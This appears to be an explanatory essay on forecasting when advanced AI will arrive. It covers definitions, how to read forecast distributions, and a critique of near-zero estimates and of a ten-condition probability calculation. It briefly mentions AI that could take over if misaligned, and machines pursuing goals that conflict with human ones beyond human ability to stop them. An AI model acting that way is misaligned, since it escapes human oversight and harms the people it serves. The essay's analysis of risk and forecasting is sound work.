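# Uncertainty about when advanced AI will arrive, near-zero forecasts, and how seriously to take the risk

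## What is being forecast, and what it means to take a risk seriously

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, usually the ability to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. Informed people's forecasts differ by decades. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast in November that AI good enough to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, while other people put the chance of human-level AI within the next 20 years below 1%. Some researchers think such systems could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. The work that might prevent one, such as safety research or international agreements, could take years or decades, so people have to decide whether to start it before anyone knows when such AI will arrive.

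### Three terms for advanced AI

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do, but forecasters define it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, found that they use the term for a family of related ideas. OpenAI's founding charter requires AI that can do most economically valuable work. Some forecasters set a much harder standard, that AI match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. One team adapted psychological tests designed for people and scored models against a well-educated adult. GPT-4 reached 27% and GPT-5 reached 57%.

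AGI also has no sharp definition. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares it to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can see the cloud from below and plan for it, and they only start arguing about where it begins once they are in the mist. The argument about AGI has already started. In February 2026, *Nature* published a piece arguing that existing models already qualify. Ord would set the bar higher but agrees that the question is now debatable.

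The term "transformative AI" defines AI by its effect on the world, whether or not it resembles a human mind. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. For example, AI could qualify by doing everything human scientists do to develop a technology that then drives such a transition, or by doing the jobs that employed most of the world's full-time workers in 2016, at about the same cost. He meant the term to be looser than AGI, because a system that was very good at designing experiments but poor at much else could still transform the world. Ord uses a similar threshold, such as AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress or that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend).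 He picks that point because plans made now mostly need to have their effect before it.

A key term in surveys is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) told the researchers surveyed that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked them to judge whether this was feasible, leaving aside whether anyone would adopt it.

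An older survey used the same label for something much easier, machines that could do most jobs as well as an ordinary human worker. Any machine that meets the newer definition also meets the older one, but not the reverse. A forecaster might expect AI to do most jobs at an average worker's level by 2035, and think that mastering the last difficult tasks and getting the cost down will take another ten years. She would answer 2035 under the older definition and 2045 under the newer one, without changing her view of the technology. In general, the probability of meeting a stricter definition by a given date can't be higher than the probability of meeting a looser one whose requirements it includes.

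Much the same thing happens when people forecast different stages of one process. Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 could both turn out right, since one of them is forecasting when a capability exists and the other when it changes the economy. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into higher productivity across the sector. (Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the old gap may be a poor guide.)

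Differences in definition do not explain all of the disagreement, however. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines could do every task and others when machines could do every occupation. The date for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, or nearly every job, and the researchers suspect that much of the gap comes from how they worded the question. People who agree on a definition and look at the same data also still reach very different conclusions.

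### How to read a forecast

A forecast of this kind is best given as a set of cumulative probabilities, each of which is the chance of arrival by a given date. This probability can't fall as the date moves later. The median is the date at which it reaches 50%. The 80% interval runs from the date at which it reaches 10% to the date at which it reaches 90%, which leaves a 1 in 5 chance that arrival falls outside the interval.

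Here are three invented people who each say "my timeline is 2040". Dates refer to the end of the year, and the columns are for 10, 20, 30 and 40 years from now.

| | By 2036 | By 2046 | By 2056 | By 2066 | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% | 2040 | 2036 to 2044 |
| Ben | 40% | 64% | 79% | 87% | 2040 | 2029 to 2071 |
| Carla | 10% | 38% | 55% | 65% | about 2053 | 2036 to after 2100 |

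Ana thinks she more or less knows when it will happen. Ben does not, and his row comes from a very simple rule: in every year that AGI has not yet arrived, he gives it a 5% chance of arriving. The chance that it stays away for *n* years in a row is then 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times, and the cumulative probability is whatever remains:

P(arrival within *n* years) = 1 − 0.95ⁿ

For 20 years this gives 1 − 0.36, or 64%. Adding 5% twenty times would give 100%, which is wrong because each year's 5% applies only if nothing happened in the earlier years. Ana's chance per year varies widely. It is tiny until the mid-2030s and then climbs steeply, to about 1 in 4 for 2041 if nothing has happened by then. The same formula can also turn a total chance into a yearly one. Someone who gives less than 1% to the next 20 years, and treats those years alike, gives each of them less than about 1 chance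 in 2,000.

Ana and Ben have the same median forecast but should still behave quite differently. Ben gives a 19% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2030, and Ana gives well under 1%. If 2046 passes without AGI, Ana will have made a bad mistake, while Ben will have given that outcome more than a 1 in 3 chance.

Carla instead means that 2040 is the single most likely year, the peak of her distribution. She gives only a 22% chance of arrival by the end of that year, because so much of her probability lies in a long tail of later decades. Real forecasts often have this shape. Ord discusses one by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. When Ord wrote, the distribution peaked in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030, and its 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after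 2050. "Four years" would have been a fair report of the median, but it would have misled nearly everyone who heard it. According to Forethought, academics may intend a named year as a median, but most listeners treat it as the date when they can start complaining that nothing has happened.

Ben, Carla and Ord all have broad distributions, meaning they put substantial probability both on the next several years and on decades much further off. Ord's median is 2038.

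### When, how bad, and whether anything would help

How worried to be about advanced AI depends on when it will arrive, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe if it does, and whether anything people do now would change that likelihood. A timeline answers only the first of these questions, but in conversation people tend to treat all three as one. Karnofsky quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who explained that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil because it was "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that". Ng was making one claim about timing and another about usefulness, and the second does not automatically follow from the first. Karnofsky kept the questions separate, limiting his post to what transformative AI is and when it might come, and leaving the risks and remedies for later.

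Some invented numbers show why the separation matters. Suppose one person accepts Ben's 64% chance of arrival in the next 20 years and puts the chance of catastrophe, given arrival, at 1%. Her overall figure is 0.64 × 0.01, or about 0.6%. A second person puts the chance of arrival over the same period at only 5%, but the chance of catastrophe given arrival at 20%. His overall figure is 1%, so he sees a greater risk even though he thinks arrival is much less likely. If preparation could remove a tenth of the danger, it would lower the risk by about 0.06 percentage points on her numbers and 0.1 on his. If it could remove none, neither would have a reason to prepare, however worried they were.

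Multiplying the three quantities is a simplification, because they depend on one another. A later arrival leaves more time to prepare, which may make catastrophe less likely. It also allows for work that takes years to have an effect, such as training researchers.

Surveys include separate questions about how bad things could be. Among the AI researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed, 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction.

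The usefulness of acting gets the least attention of the three. Sarma and colleagues observe that an official who sees a 20% forecast for an event learns little about whether a given policy would change that probability, and they think this is partly why governments have made so little use of forecasts. They also note that AI could become dangerous in particular areas, such as cybersecurity or biological research, before it meets any definition of AGI. A very low probability of AGI therefore doesn't guarantee safety from AI in general, although it is relevant to the dangers that only a broadly capable system would pose.

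### Why 20 years

The choice of 20 years owes much to Karnofsky's 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, and not to anything in the technology. He said that the only defensible position on timing was very high uncertainty, but he still put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more, with moderate confidence. He was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put it at 1% or more. Open Philanthropy was using these estimates to decide what to fund. Without them, Karnofsky wrote, AI risk would probably still have been one of its focus areas but would have ranked lower. Later work at the same organisation used the end of 2036 as its target date so that readers could compare the results with his.

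This was a bold claim in 2016. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalls in *"Long" Timelines to Advanced AI Have Gotten Crazy Short* (2025) that the post devoted 8,500 words to defending the claim that the chance was greater than 10%. In the debate she describes, people with "short" timelines thought extremely advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, so preparation should begin at once. People with "long" timelines replied that there was no evidence it would come in, say, the next 30 years, so preparation would be a waste of time. Twenty years was a useful dividing line because it was at the far end of the first group's range and well within the period the second group ruled out. It is also about long enough for slow kinds of preparation to produce results.

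The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have since shifted. Ord's example of a short timeline comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in early 2025 that AI resembling a country of geniuses would almost certainly exist by 2030. His example of a long one comes from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median forecast for the full automation of remote work is 2045. So a person can now be said to have long timelines while giving a 50% chance within about 20 years, when in 2016 a 10% chance over a similar period needed a lengthy defence.

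This describes people who follow AI closely, and perhaps few others. A reader of Toner's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that when a room of computational physicists was asked whether AI could soon replace them, they laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". The reader conceded that the physicists might not know the latest models, but added that people in technology circles might not know how hard physics is.

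Sarma and colleagues report that past forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead regardless of when they were asked, though the finding rests on a small set of predictions. A guess of "about 20 years" may therefore sometimes express little more than a feeling that AGI is possible but not close. It also matters when a 20-year forecast was made. Karnofsky's 20 years end in 2036, now ten years away, whereas a claim made today about the next 20 years runs to the end of 2046.

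### Four positions

Some people think the chance of AGI within 20 years is close to zero, because current methods lack abilities that AGI would need and they see no sign that those abilities will arrive in time. Others, including Ord, think nobody can rule out either an early or a late arrival, and that this wide uncertainty is a reason to prepare more because the stakes are so high. A third group thinks that probabilities for an unprecedented event rest on too little evidence to guide action. A fourth group expects AGI within a few years. Lifland and colleagues expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in that time, provided nobody deliberately slows progress by much.

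The near-zero and few-years positions are forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. The other two concern what to do when we can't forecast this well, so they are compatible with a range of dates. For example, Kokotajlo is a leading figure among those who expect advanced AI soon, but Ord uses Kokotajlo's distribution, with its interval of more than 20 years, as evidence that nobody knows when it will arrive.

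## Why some people put the chance within 20 years near zero

Few of the people who think AGI is very far off give a number for the next 20 years. One exception is a 2023 estimate that multiplies the chances of ten separate conditions. The next closest claims come from academics who argue that human-level AI is impossible, or possible only in principle. Other sceptics give very low probabilities for shorter periods. Yarrow Bouchard's *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025) put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at significantly less than 1 in 1,000. An update that November put the chance by the end of 2034 at significantly less than 1 in 5,000 (0.02%).

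If the yearly chance stayed at the level the second figure implies, the chance over 20 years would be about 0.04%. But Bouchard doesn't say it would stay there, and concedes that the missing knowledge might come soon or take much longer than 100 years. Bouchard objects to confidence that AGI will arrive within a few years, but would have "no qualms" with people who said they had no idea when it would arrive. Someone could accept the whole post and still give AGI a substantial chance of arriving in the 2040s.

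It matters how long a period each reason for scepticism covers, because some would rule out AGI for ever if they were right, while others only make it look unlikely in the next several years.

### Human-level AI is impossible

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Jobst Landgrebe founded a German AI company, Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, and both are enthusiastic about AI that does particular jobs. They also accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, so their argument doesn't depend on a soul or any other non-physical ingredient. In simplified form, it runs:

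1. An AGI would need intelligence at least comparable to a human being's.
2. The only way to engineer that is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system's behaviour, engineers need a mathematical model that can predict it.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system, and the brain is a complex system.
5. Therefore AGI is impossible.

Here "complex" is a technical term for systems whose next state depends on much more than their last one or two, and about which averages over time and space lose information. Human conversation is one of their main examples. What a remark means depends on the setting, what the speakers both know and what each wants at that moment, so past conversations are not a reliable sample of future ones. A machine would then have no adequate data to learn from.

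Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and conclude that it will never be built. They apply this conclusion even to machines with the general intelligence of a crow. They say that getting around the obstacle would take discoveries more far-reaching than the invention of calculus, and they see no proposal for how to do it. The second edition of their book (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025), published after chatbots had become widespread, keeps the same core argument.

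If they are right, the chance of AGI is zero, whether within 20 years or 1,000. The best reply comes from Rapaport (2023), from Smith's own university. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, he points out that the book shows at most that today's mathematics can't produce AGI. The book repeatedly refers to "known" or "available" models and contains no proof that other kinds can't exist. He also notes that the book cites a textbook on complex systems that takes the opposite view, that such systems can be understood and are "algorithmic".

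His other objection, to the second step, is that AGI doesn't have to emulate human intelligence, only simulate it. Emulating something means copying how it works inside, while simulating it means producing the same results by any method. A pocket calculator gets the same answers as a person doing long multiplication without copying how the person thinks. AGI's results don't have to be perfect, either. Landgrebe and Smith ask for mathematically provable reliability from self-driving cars, which no human driver has. Human abilities also vary widely, and as Rapaport says, an AGI only has to get within that range.

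This second objection seems to undercut the whole argument, because AI since the book's first edition has developed by the route the argument rules out. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, and their developers built them without first working out how to predict a brain.

Anyone who uses an impossibility argument to justify a figure below 1% has to be nearly certain that the argument is correct. Suppose someone would otherwise give AGI a 30% chance in the next 20 years, and is 90% confident in Landgrebe and Smith's impossibility argument. The 10% chance that the argument is wrong still leaves a 3% chance of AGI (10% of 30%). To get below 1%, they would need to be about 97% confident in the argument.

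### Learning to behave like a person is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, the cognitive scientists and computer scientists van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. They grant that human thinking is a form of computation, which implies that some program exists that behaves like a person. But they claim that nobody could find it by machine learning in any feasible amount of time.

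They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under far better conditions than any real one. She can draw as many examples as she likes of situations paired with what people do in them, without errors or bias in the data. She can use any machine learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program, small enough to fit in her computer's memory, that chooses human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance would. In symbols, her program A must satisfy

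P(A's response to a situation is human-like) ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

where |B| is the number of possible responses, |Bₛ| is the number that people might give in situation *s*, and *n* measures how complex the situations are. If people might give any of 4 responses out of a possible 16, guessing is right 25% of the time, and Ingenia has to beat 25% by the small margin ε. The margin may shrink as situations become more complex, as long as it doesn't shrink too fast. She doesn't even have to succeed every time she tries.

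According to the theorem, this modest task is intractable, meaning that the time and data it requires grow out of all proportion to the complexity of the situations. The proof is by contradiction and starts from a problem that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. The solver receives strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1, and must determine whether some short program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. One of the two is guaranteed to be true.

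Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for learning human-like behaviour. The solver could feed it the puzzle's strings and labels as though they were situations and human responses, then test the resulting program on new strings. If the program beat a coin toss, the perfect program must exist. If it still failed after enough attempts, the solver could conclude that no perfect program exists. Either way, the solver would have solved the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so Ingenia can't have had a fast method.

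Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built "within the next few decades or so" is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. No other formal argument comes as close to a near-zero estimate for 20 years. They extend this conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because a fast way to make and assemble the pieces would be a fast way to make the whole.

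The flaw is in the step that uses the puzzle's data to represent human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, observes that the proof lets the data follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently. Human behaviour is much more restricted. Chess players' moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. The theorem therefore shows that no fast method can learn every possible pattern, which was already well known, but it doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the patterns such a method can't learn.

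Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known image collection. Every step still works, so the proof would show that no computer could feasibly learn to label those photographs, but neural networks learned to do so more than a decade ago. A similar substitution would "prove" that a computer can't learn to tell dark images from light ones.

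Networks succeeded with photographs partly because their design suited the structure of natural images. The theorem doesn't establish whether any design would suit human behaviour equally well. Some patterns are unlearnable, such as the output of certain encryption methods when the key is secret, but nobody has shown that such patterns are an important part of human behaviour. Ingenia's ideal conditions don't make the argument work either, because although they make her task easier in several ways, the unrestricted patterns make it harder.

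The theorem also sets a standard so low that existing systems appear to meet it. Language models predict what people will write far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues would answer that the models resemble people only in lenient tests, and that the resemblance must break down as situations get more complex. That could be true, but it would be an experimental finding, and the theorem would add nothing to it. Guerzhoy does not claim to show that human-level AI is feasible. The question remains open, and that does not justify a probability near zero.

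### Current methods lack something essential

Most sceptics think AGI is possible but doubt that today's methods will produce it. Bouchard argues that general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly from very little, and that a large collection of slowly learned skills is no substitute. The main example is AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II. AlphaStar reached the level of top players by studying a large set of human games and then playing against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A professional who had played for 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have about 23 years of practice. Even with this overestimate of human practice, people learn the game more than 2,500 times as fast as AlphaStar did.

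Humans also keep learning. Some leading StarCraft II players suspected that AlphaStar's win rate stopped improving because opponents who faced it repeatedly learned how to beat it, while it stayed the same. Bouchard thinks nearly all jobs require this kind of continued learning, because the world keeps changing and workers have to adapt with little new information to go on.

The usual answer is to make up for AI systems' slowness with extra data and computing power, but both are limited. For many skills, the data don't exist. Privacy keeps almost all psychotherapy sessions unrecorded, and there may be no videos of a factory worker using some obscure tool. Computing power is also a constraint because language models learn partly by reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error. Bouchard cites Toby Ord's calculation that scaling this up by as much again as companies already have would use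 five times as much electricity as the world generates in a year.

This is a serious case against reaching AGI just by making current systems bigger, but it is weaker as a forecast. Slow learning matters less where a system can easily get a lot of practice, as it can in a simulator or in software that can check its own results. It also matters less because what one copy of a system learns can be shared with every other copy. Language models can also pick up some new tasks from a few examples in a prompt, although they normally lose what they learned when the conversation ends. Ord's calculation assumes that the methods don't become more efficient, and he evidently doesn't think it makes AGI remote, since his median forecast is 2038.

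Bouchard accepts that AI has been getting better at learning from less data, and claims only that it won't catch up with people within the next decade. The post also asked why language models had never produced a single correct new idea in any academic field. AI systems have now produced many, most clearly in mathematics during 2026, so at least that part of the argument no longer holds.

Many researchers shared the general doubt about scaling. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence ran a survey for its report on the future of AI research (AAAI 2025), and 76% of respondents said "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The survey had 475 participants, two-thirds of them academics, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The report listed several abilities that current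 systems lacked, including long-term planning, continual learning and a structured memory for particular events.

The 76% may not describe all 475 participants, though news reports often presented it that way. Participants chose which of the report's topics to answer questions on. Only 31% answered questions on embodied AI, which covers robots and other systems with bodies, and 36% answered those for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*. If the AGI chapter drew a similar share, the figure comes from fewer than 200 people who were especially interested in the subject.

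A bigger limitation is that the question is about a method rather than a date. A researcher who thinks scaling is very unlikely to work might expect a better method in 5 years or in 50. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the median forecast for machines doing every task was 2047, only about 20 years away. The two surveys had different respondents, but one person could consistently agree with both results.

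The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, doubts the focus on scaling but is still concerned about AGI. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* quotes him as saying that the vast investments in scaling "always seemed to me to be misplaced". He also co-chaired the AAAI report's chapter on ethics and safety, which sets out the argument that machines more capable than people would very likely pursue goals that conflict with ours, and that we would be unable to stop them.

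Other prominent critics of current methods have given timelines that don't support an estimate below 1% for the next 20 years. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks language models are the wrong route and has published a plan for a different one. In a 2024 interview he said that reaching human-level AI by his plan would take at least a decade and probably much longer, which allows for dates after 2046 but doesn't exclude earlier ones. By early 2025 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of neural networks, was talking about AGI in perhaps 10 or 20 years. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, said in 2024 that there was a 25% chance of understanding intelligence by 2030.

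### A missing idea takes decades to become engineering

A sceptic who thinks current methods won't lead to advanced AI also needs a reason to think an alternative would take more than 20 years. Somebody first has to have the missing idea, and nobody can predict when that will happen, since predicting the content of a discovery would amount to making it. Turning the idea into a working technology then tends to be slow. Researchers described the core of backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, around 1970, but those networks began to outperform other methods at recognising images only about four decades later.

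Van Rooij and colleagues give a reason to expect slow progress on the first part as well. They think the science of the mind advances through careful theoretical work that nobody can automate or hurry. If engineers had to wait for a good theory of human thought, they might wait a very long time.

However, engineers often build things before scientists can explain them. They built steam engines before physicists had worked out thermodynamics, and language models without a theory of how people use language. The delay between idea and technology also varies widely. Chemists discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and the first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945, less than seven years later. OpenAI released its first GPT model in 2018, and by 2025 hundreds of millions of people were using its successors.

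A new idea today would also start with advantages that neural networks lacked in 1970, including enormous data centres, mature software and many trained researchers. Engineers have tuned some of this for the current method, so it would be useless to a very different one. But a 40-year delay now seems more like an extreme case than a sensible default.

A simple calculation shows how strong the assumptions behind a near-zero forecast have to be. Suppose AGI requires exactly one more idea, nobody has it yet, and the chance of someone finding it is the same every year. The table gives the chance of AGI within 20 years under these assumptions. If turning the idea into AGI takes 10 years, for example, someone has to find it in the first 10.

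| Chance per year of finding the idea | 5 years to develop it | 10 years to develop it | 15 years to develop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 37% | 26% | 14% |
| 1% | 14% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.2% | 3% | 2% | 1% |

Only the bottom right corner comes close to the near-zero position. It combines a slow 15 years of development with an idea that would take 500 years to find on average. A sceptic could also reach a very low figure by assuming that several ideas are missing, each dependent on the one before, or that development would take 20 years or more. Those views are possible but need their own support. The model also leaves out the possibility that someone has already had the idea, which would raise the chance. LeCun and Sutton both published their research plans in 2022, and each presumably thinks he has had it.

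The argument does support a low figure for the next few years. If AGI requires a discovery that nobody has made yet, followed by 10 years of development, it has no chance of arriving by the end of 2032, however soon somebody makes the discovery. This is roughly Bouchard's view, and it fits a forecast that stays close to zero for a decade and then rises.

### A demanding definition of AGI

Some people give low estimates because they require AGI to do more than cognitive work. Bouchard says an AGI must be able to see, learn practical skills such as working with unusual factory equipment, and adapt to new situations as quickly as people do. Anyone who defines AGI as a machine that can do every human job, including nursing and plumbing, has to forecast robotics as well as software.

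The AAAI report's chapter on embodied AI presents a scientific argument for including a body, which is that intelligence develops when a body interacts with a real environment. On this view, a system that only reads text or watches video can't learn how to act in the world and misses the common sense that people never bother to write down. Among the respondents who chose this topic, 75% agreed that embodiment is important for the future of AI research. But the chapter finds "no intrinsic obstacles" to embodied systems that match or exceed human performance, and says researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks. It therefore gives little support for a figure near zero.

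Mass deployment is an even stricter requirement. Google started its self-driving car project in 2009. In August 2025 its successor, Waymo, said it had 2,000 cars in commercial service. Driverless cars were carrying paying passengers in several US cities, but they made up less than 0.001% of the country's roughly 280 million registered vehicles. If AGI means that machines have taken over most human work, including physical work, then a very low probability for the next 20 years is quite defensible, because someone would have to build, sell and maintain the machines, and governments would have to allow them.

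But such a figure doesn't apply to weaker definitions. A person could consistently give a 25% chance by 2046 to AI that can do nearly all cognitive work, 5% to machines that can also do every physical job, and less than 1% to machines that are doing most physical jobs in practice. The first of these matters most for catastrophic risk, because software that could run a research programme or a cyberattack better than any team of people would be dangerous long before robots were doing most physical jobs.

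### Distrust of the people making the forecasts

Many sceptics also distrust those who predict AGI soon. AI companies need investors, and a company that seems about to build AGI looks far more valuable than one that sells useful software. Van Rooij and colleagues say that one meaning of "AI" is a marketing label that helps people sell technology and win funding. They also describe a habit in the field of treating a better score than last year's as a good score. Others object that companies talk about extreme future dangers to make their products seem important and to distract from harm they are already causing. The AAAI report mentions this suspicion, but says one can reasonably question whether a company benefits from the idea that its technology will end humanity.

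To some listeners, talk of AGI also resembles prophecy. Believers describe an event that will bring either paradise or the end of the world, form close communities, and set a date that they tend to push back when it passes. Earlier failed predictions of AGI make the comparison more persuasive. People who have heard similar claims in religion or about previous technologies have some reason to be wary.

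Distrust is a good reason to ignore certain forecasts, and it can lower an estimate a long way for someone who had relied on them. But it can't bring the estimate near zero unless the other evidence already supports a figure that low. Suppose the head of an AI company would announce that AGI was five years away whether it was or not. The announcement then carries no information, and a listener should go back to whatever probability the other evidence supports. It would count against AGI being close only if company heads were less likely to make such announcements when AGI really was close, which seems improbable. Moreover, some of those who expect AGI soon don't work for AI companies and would much prefer to be wrong.

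Sceptics have interests and loyalties too. Van Rooij and colleagues write that AI engineering has been "trespassing" on cognitive science, their own field. A researcher who has spent a career on one approach to AI may also be slow to admit that another is working. But we can't judge from this whether van Rooij and colleagues' theorem applies to human behaviour.

People who expect AGI soon are sometimes quick to offer psychological explanations for near-zero estimates. Perhaps sceptics find the idea too strange or too frightening to take seriously. That may be true of some people, but the history of the field also suggests a more flattering explanation. The AAAI report says that AI went through several "winters", when funding and respect collapsed after researchers had promised too much, and that the survivors learned to avoid speculating about the future. Reluctance to name early dates may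 partly be a habit from those years. Bouchard describes an opposite pressure, an impulse to raise very low estimates so that they would look more like everyone else's. These explanations may account for why a person finds an argument attractive, but the argument could still be right.

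## Whether a calculation can justify a figure below 1%

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions and got 0.4%. They wrote it for a contest in which Open Philanthropy invited people to challenge its views on AI. Their estimate is unusually easy to argue with, which is a virtue, because anyone who rejects the result can identify which of the ten probabilities they disagree with.

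### Ten conditions and their product

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders use "transformative AGI" to mean, roughly, AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at or below the cost of a person. This is much more demanding than doing nearly all cognitive work, because it requires robots as well as software, and the AI must also be cheap. They say explicitly that neither an expensive superhuman AGI nor a cheap AGI with uneven abilities would qualify.

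The second column below gives their probability for each condition, assuming that the conditions above it hold. The last two columns are invented alternatives.

| Condition, by 2043 | Their figure | Higher guesses | Lower guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Someone finds a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% | 60% | 25% |
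| Running an AGI costs less than $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% | 40% | 8% |
| Companies develop cheap, good robots and make them in large numbers | 60% | 75% | 45% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 65% | 30% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% | 95% | 85% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 85% | 55% |
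| A pandemic does not derail it | 90% | 95% | 85% |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% | 97% | 92% |
| All ten | 0.4% | 5.6% | 0.02% |

The first five of their figures multiply to about 1%. The other five are the chances of avoiding various events that could interrupt AI development, and including them reduces the result to 0.4%.

None of the higher guesses is more than 24 percentage points above Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's own, yet together they make the product 14 times as large. The lower guesses make it about 17 times smaller. Few people could confidently choose between 60% and 80% for the first condition, or for most of the others, so the method can't determine the answer even to within a factor of ten. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected readers to try other numbers. They thought even 3% was unlikely, and that getting above 10% required probabilities that felt unreasonably high.

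The low estimate depends heavily on the deadline. "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" gives a 0.4% chance by 2043 but a 41% chance by 2100, so it doesn't treat AGI as impossible or centuries away. Together, the two figures imply an average chance of about 0.02% a year before 2043 and about 0.9% a year afterwards, which is about 45 times as high. That could be right if most of the obstacles, such as the need to build factories, take a long time to clear. But it also means that a ten-year error in the schedule could greatly change the estimate for 2043.

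### The conditions in late 2026

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders published their estimate about three months after the release of GPT-4, and some of the figures have aged better than others.

The algorithms look closer than they did. Models now do skilled work in many fields, although nobody has shown one that can do nearly everything a person can. Whether AI learns faster than people depends on whether one measures practice or calendar time. Models need far more practice, as Bouchard argues, but thousands of copies can practise at once, so they can finish much sooner. Running many copies helps less with physical skills, which the definition also requires.

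The 16% for running costs is the lowest figure on the list. It depends on how much computation it takes to match a person and how cheap computation will become, both of which are hard to know. Since 2023 the price of a given level of performance has fallen quickly. Models do an hour's worth of human work for far less than $25 on many of the tasks they can do at all, though the strongest models can cost more when they work for a long time on a hard problem. Nobody knows what it would cost to run an AI that could do everything, but 16% now looks low.

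Robots are the furthest behind, and none on sale can do a nurse's or a plumber's job. Companies are building data centres on a huge scale, and the supply of chips and electricity limits how fast they can build. How much more capacity they need depends on how much computation it takes to replace each worker, which is unknown and also affects the running costs.

None of the five interruptions has happened. Governments have restricted exports of advanced chips, but no government has halted AI development, and neither has an AI accident, war, pandemic or depression. About 16 of the original 20 years remain, so if the danger is spread evenly over the period, getting through the first few years raises the chance of avoiding all five only from 38% to about 45%.

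If someone adopts the higher guesses for the first three conditions and leaves the other seven unchanged, the product is 2%, five times the original but still low. Recent progress in software therefore has a limited effect on the probability of meeting a definition this demanding.

### Conditions that share a cause

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection that their method is a trick, since a long enough list of steps can make almost anything look improbable. They reply that each probability assumes the earlier steps have succeeded. The 16%, for example, is the chance of low running costs if the algorithms exist and AGI learns quickly. Multiplying such conditional probabilities is correct, and anyone who thinks the steps tend to succeed together can raise the later figures.

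People may not raise these probabilities enough. Suppose matching human thought takes much less computation than most people feared. Researchers could test more ideas with the chips they had, so they would probably find the algorithms sooner. AGI would also be cheaper to run, and the world would need fewer new chip factories and power stations. The first, third and fifth conditions would therefore all be easier to meet.

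An invented example shows how much this can matter. If five conditions each have a 50% chance and are independent, the chance that all five hold is about 3%. But suppose AI is equally likely to be an easier problem than it looks or a harder one, and each condition has a 90% chance if it is easier and a 10% chance if it is harder. Each condition still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is now about 30%. Someone who correctly estimated each condition on the assumption that the earlier ones held would give the first 50%, the second 82% and each of the rest about 90%, because every condition that holds is evidence that the problem is an easier one.

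The estimate may also count the same setback twice. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of it, titled *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a commenter asked what exactly the 60% for algorithms covered. The argument for that figure drew on evidence that complicated projects often go wrong in practice, and later conditions lowered the total again for algorithms that worked but took too long to be useful.

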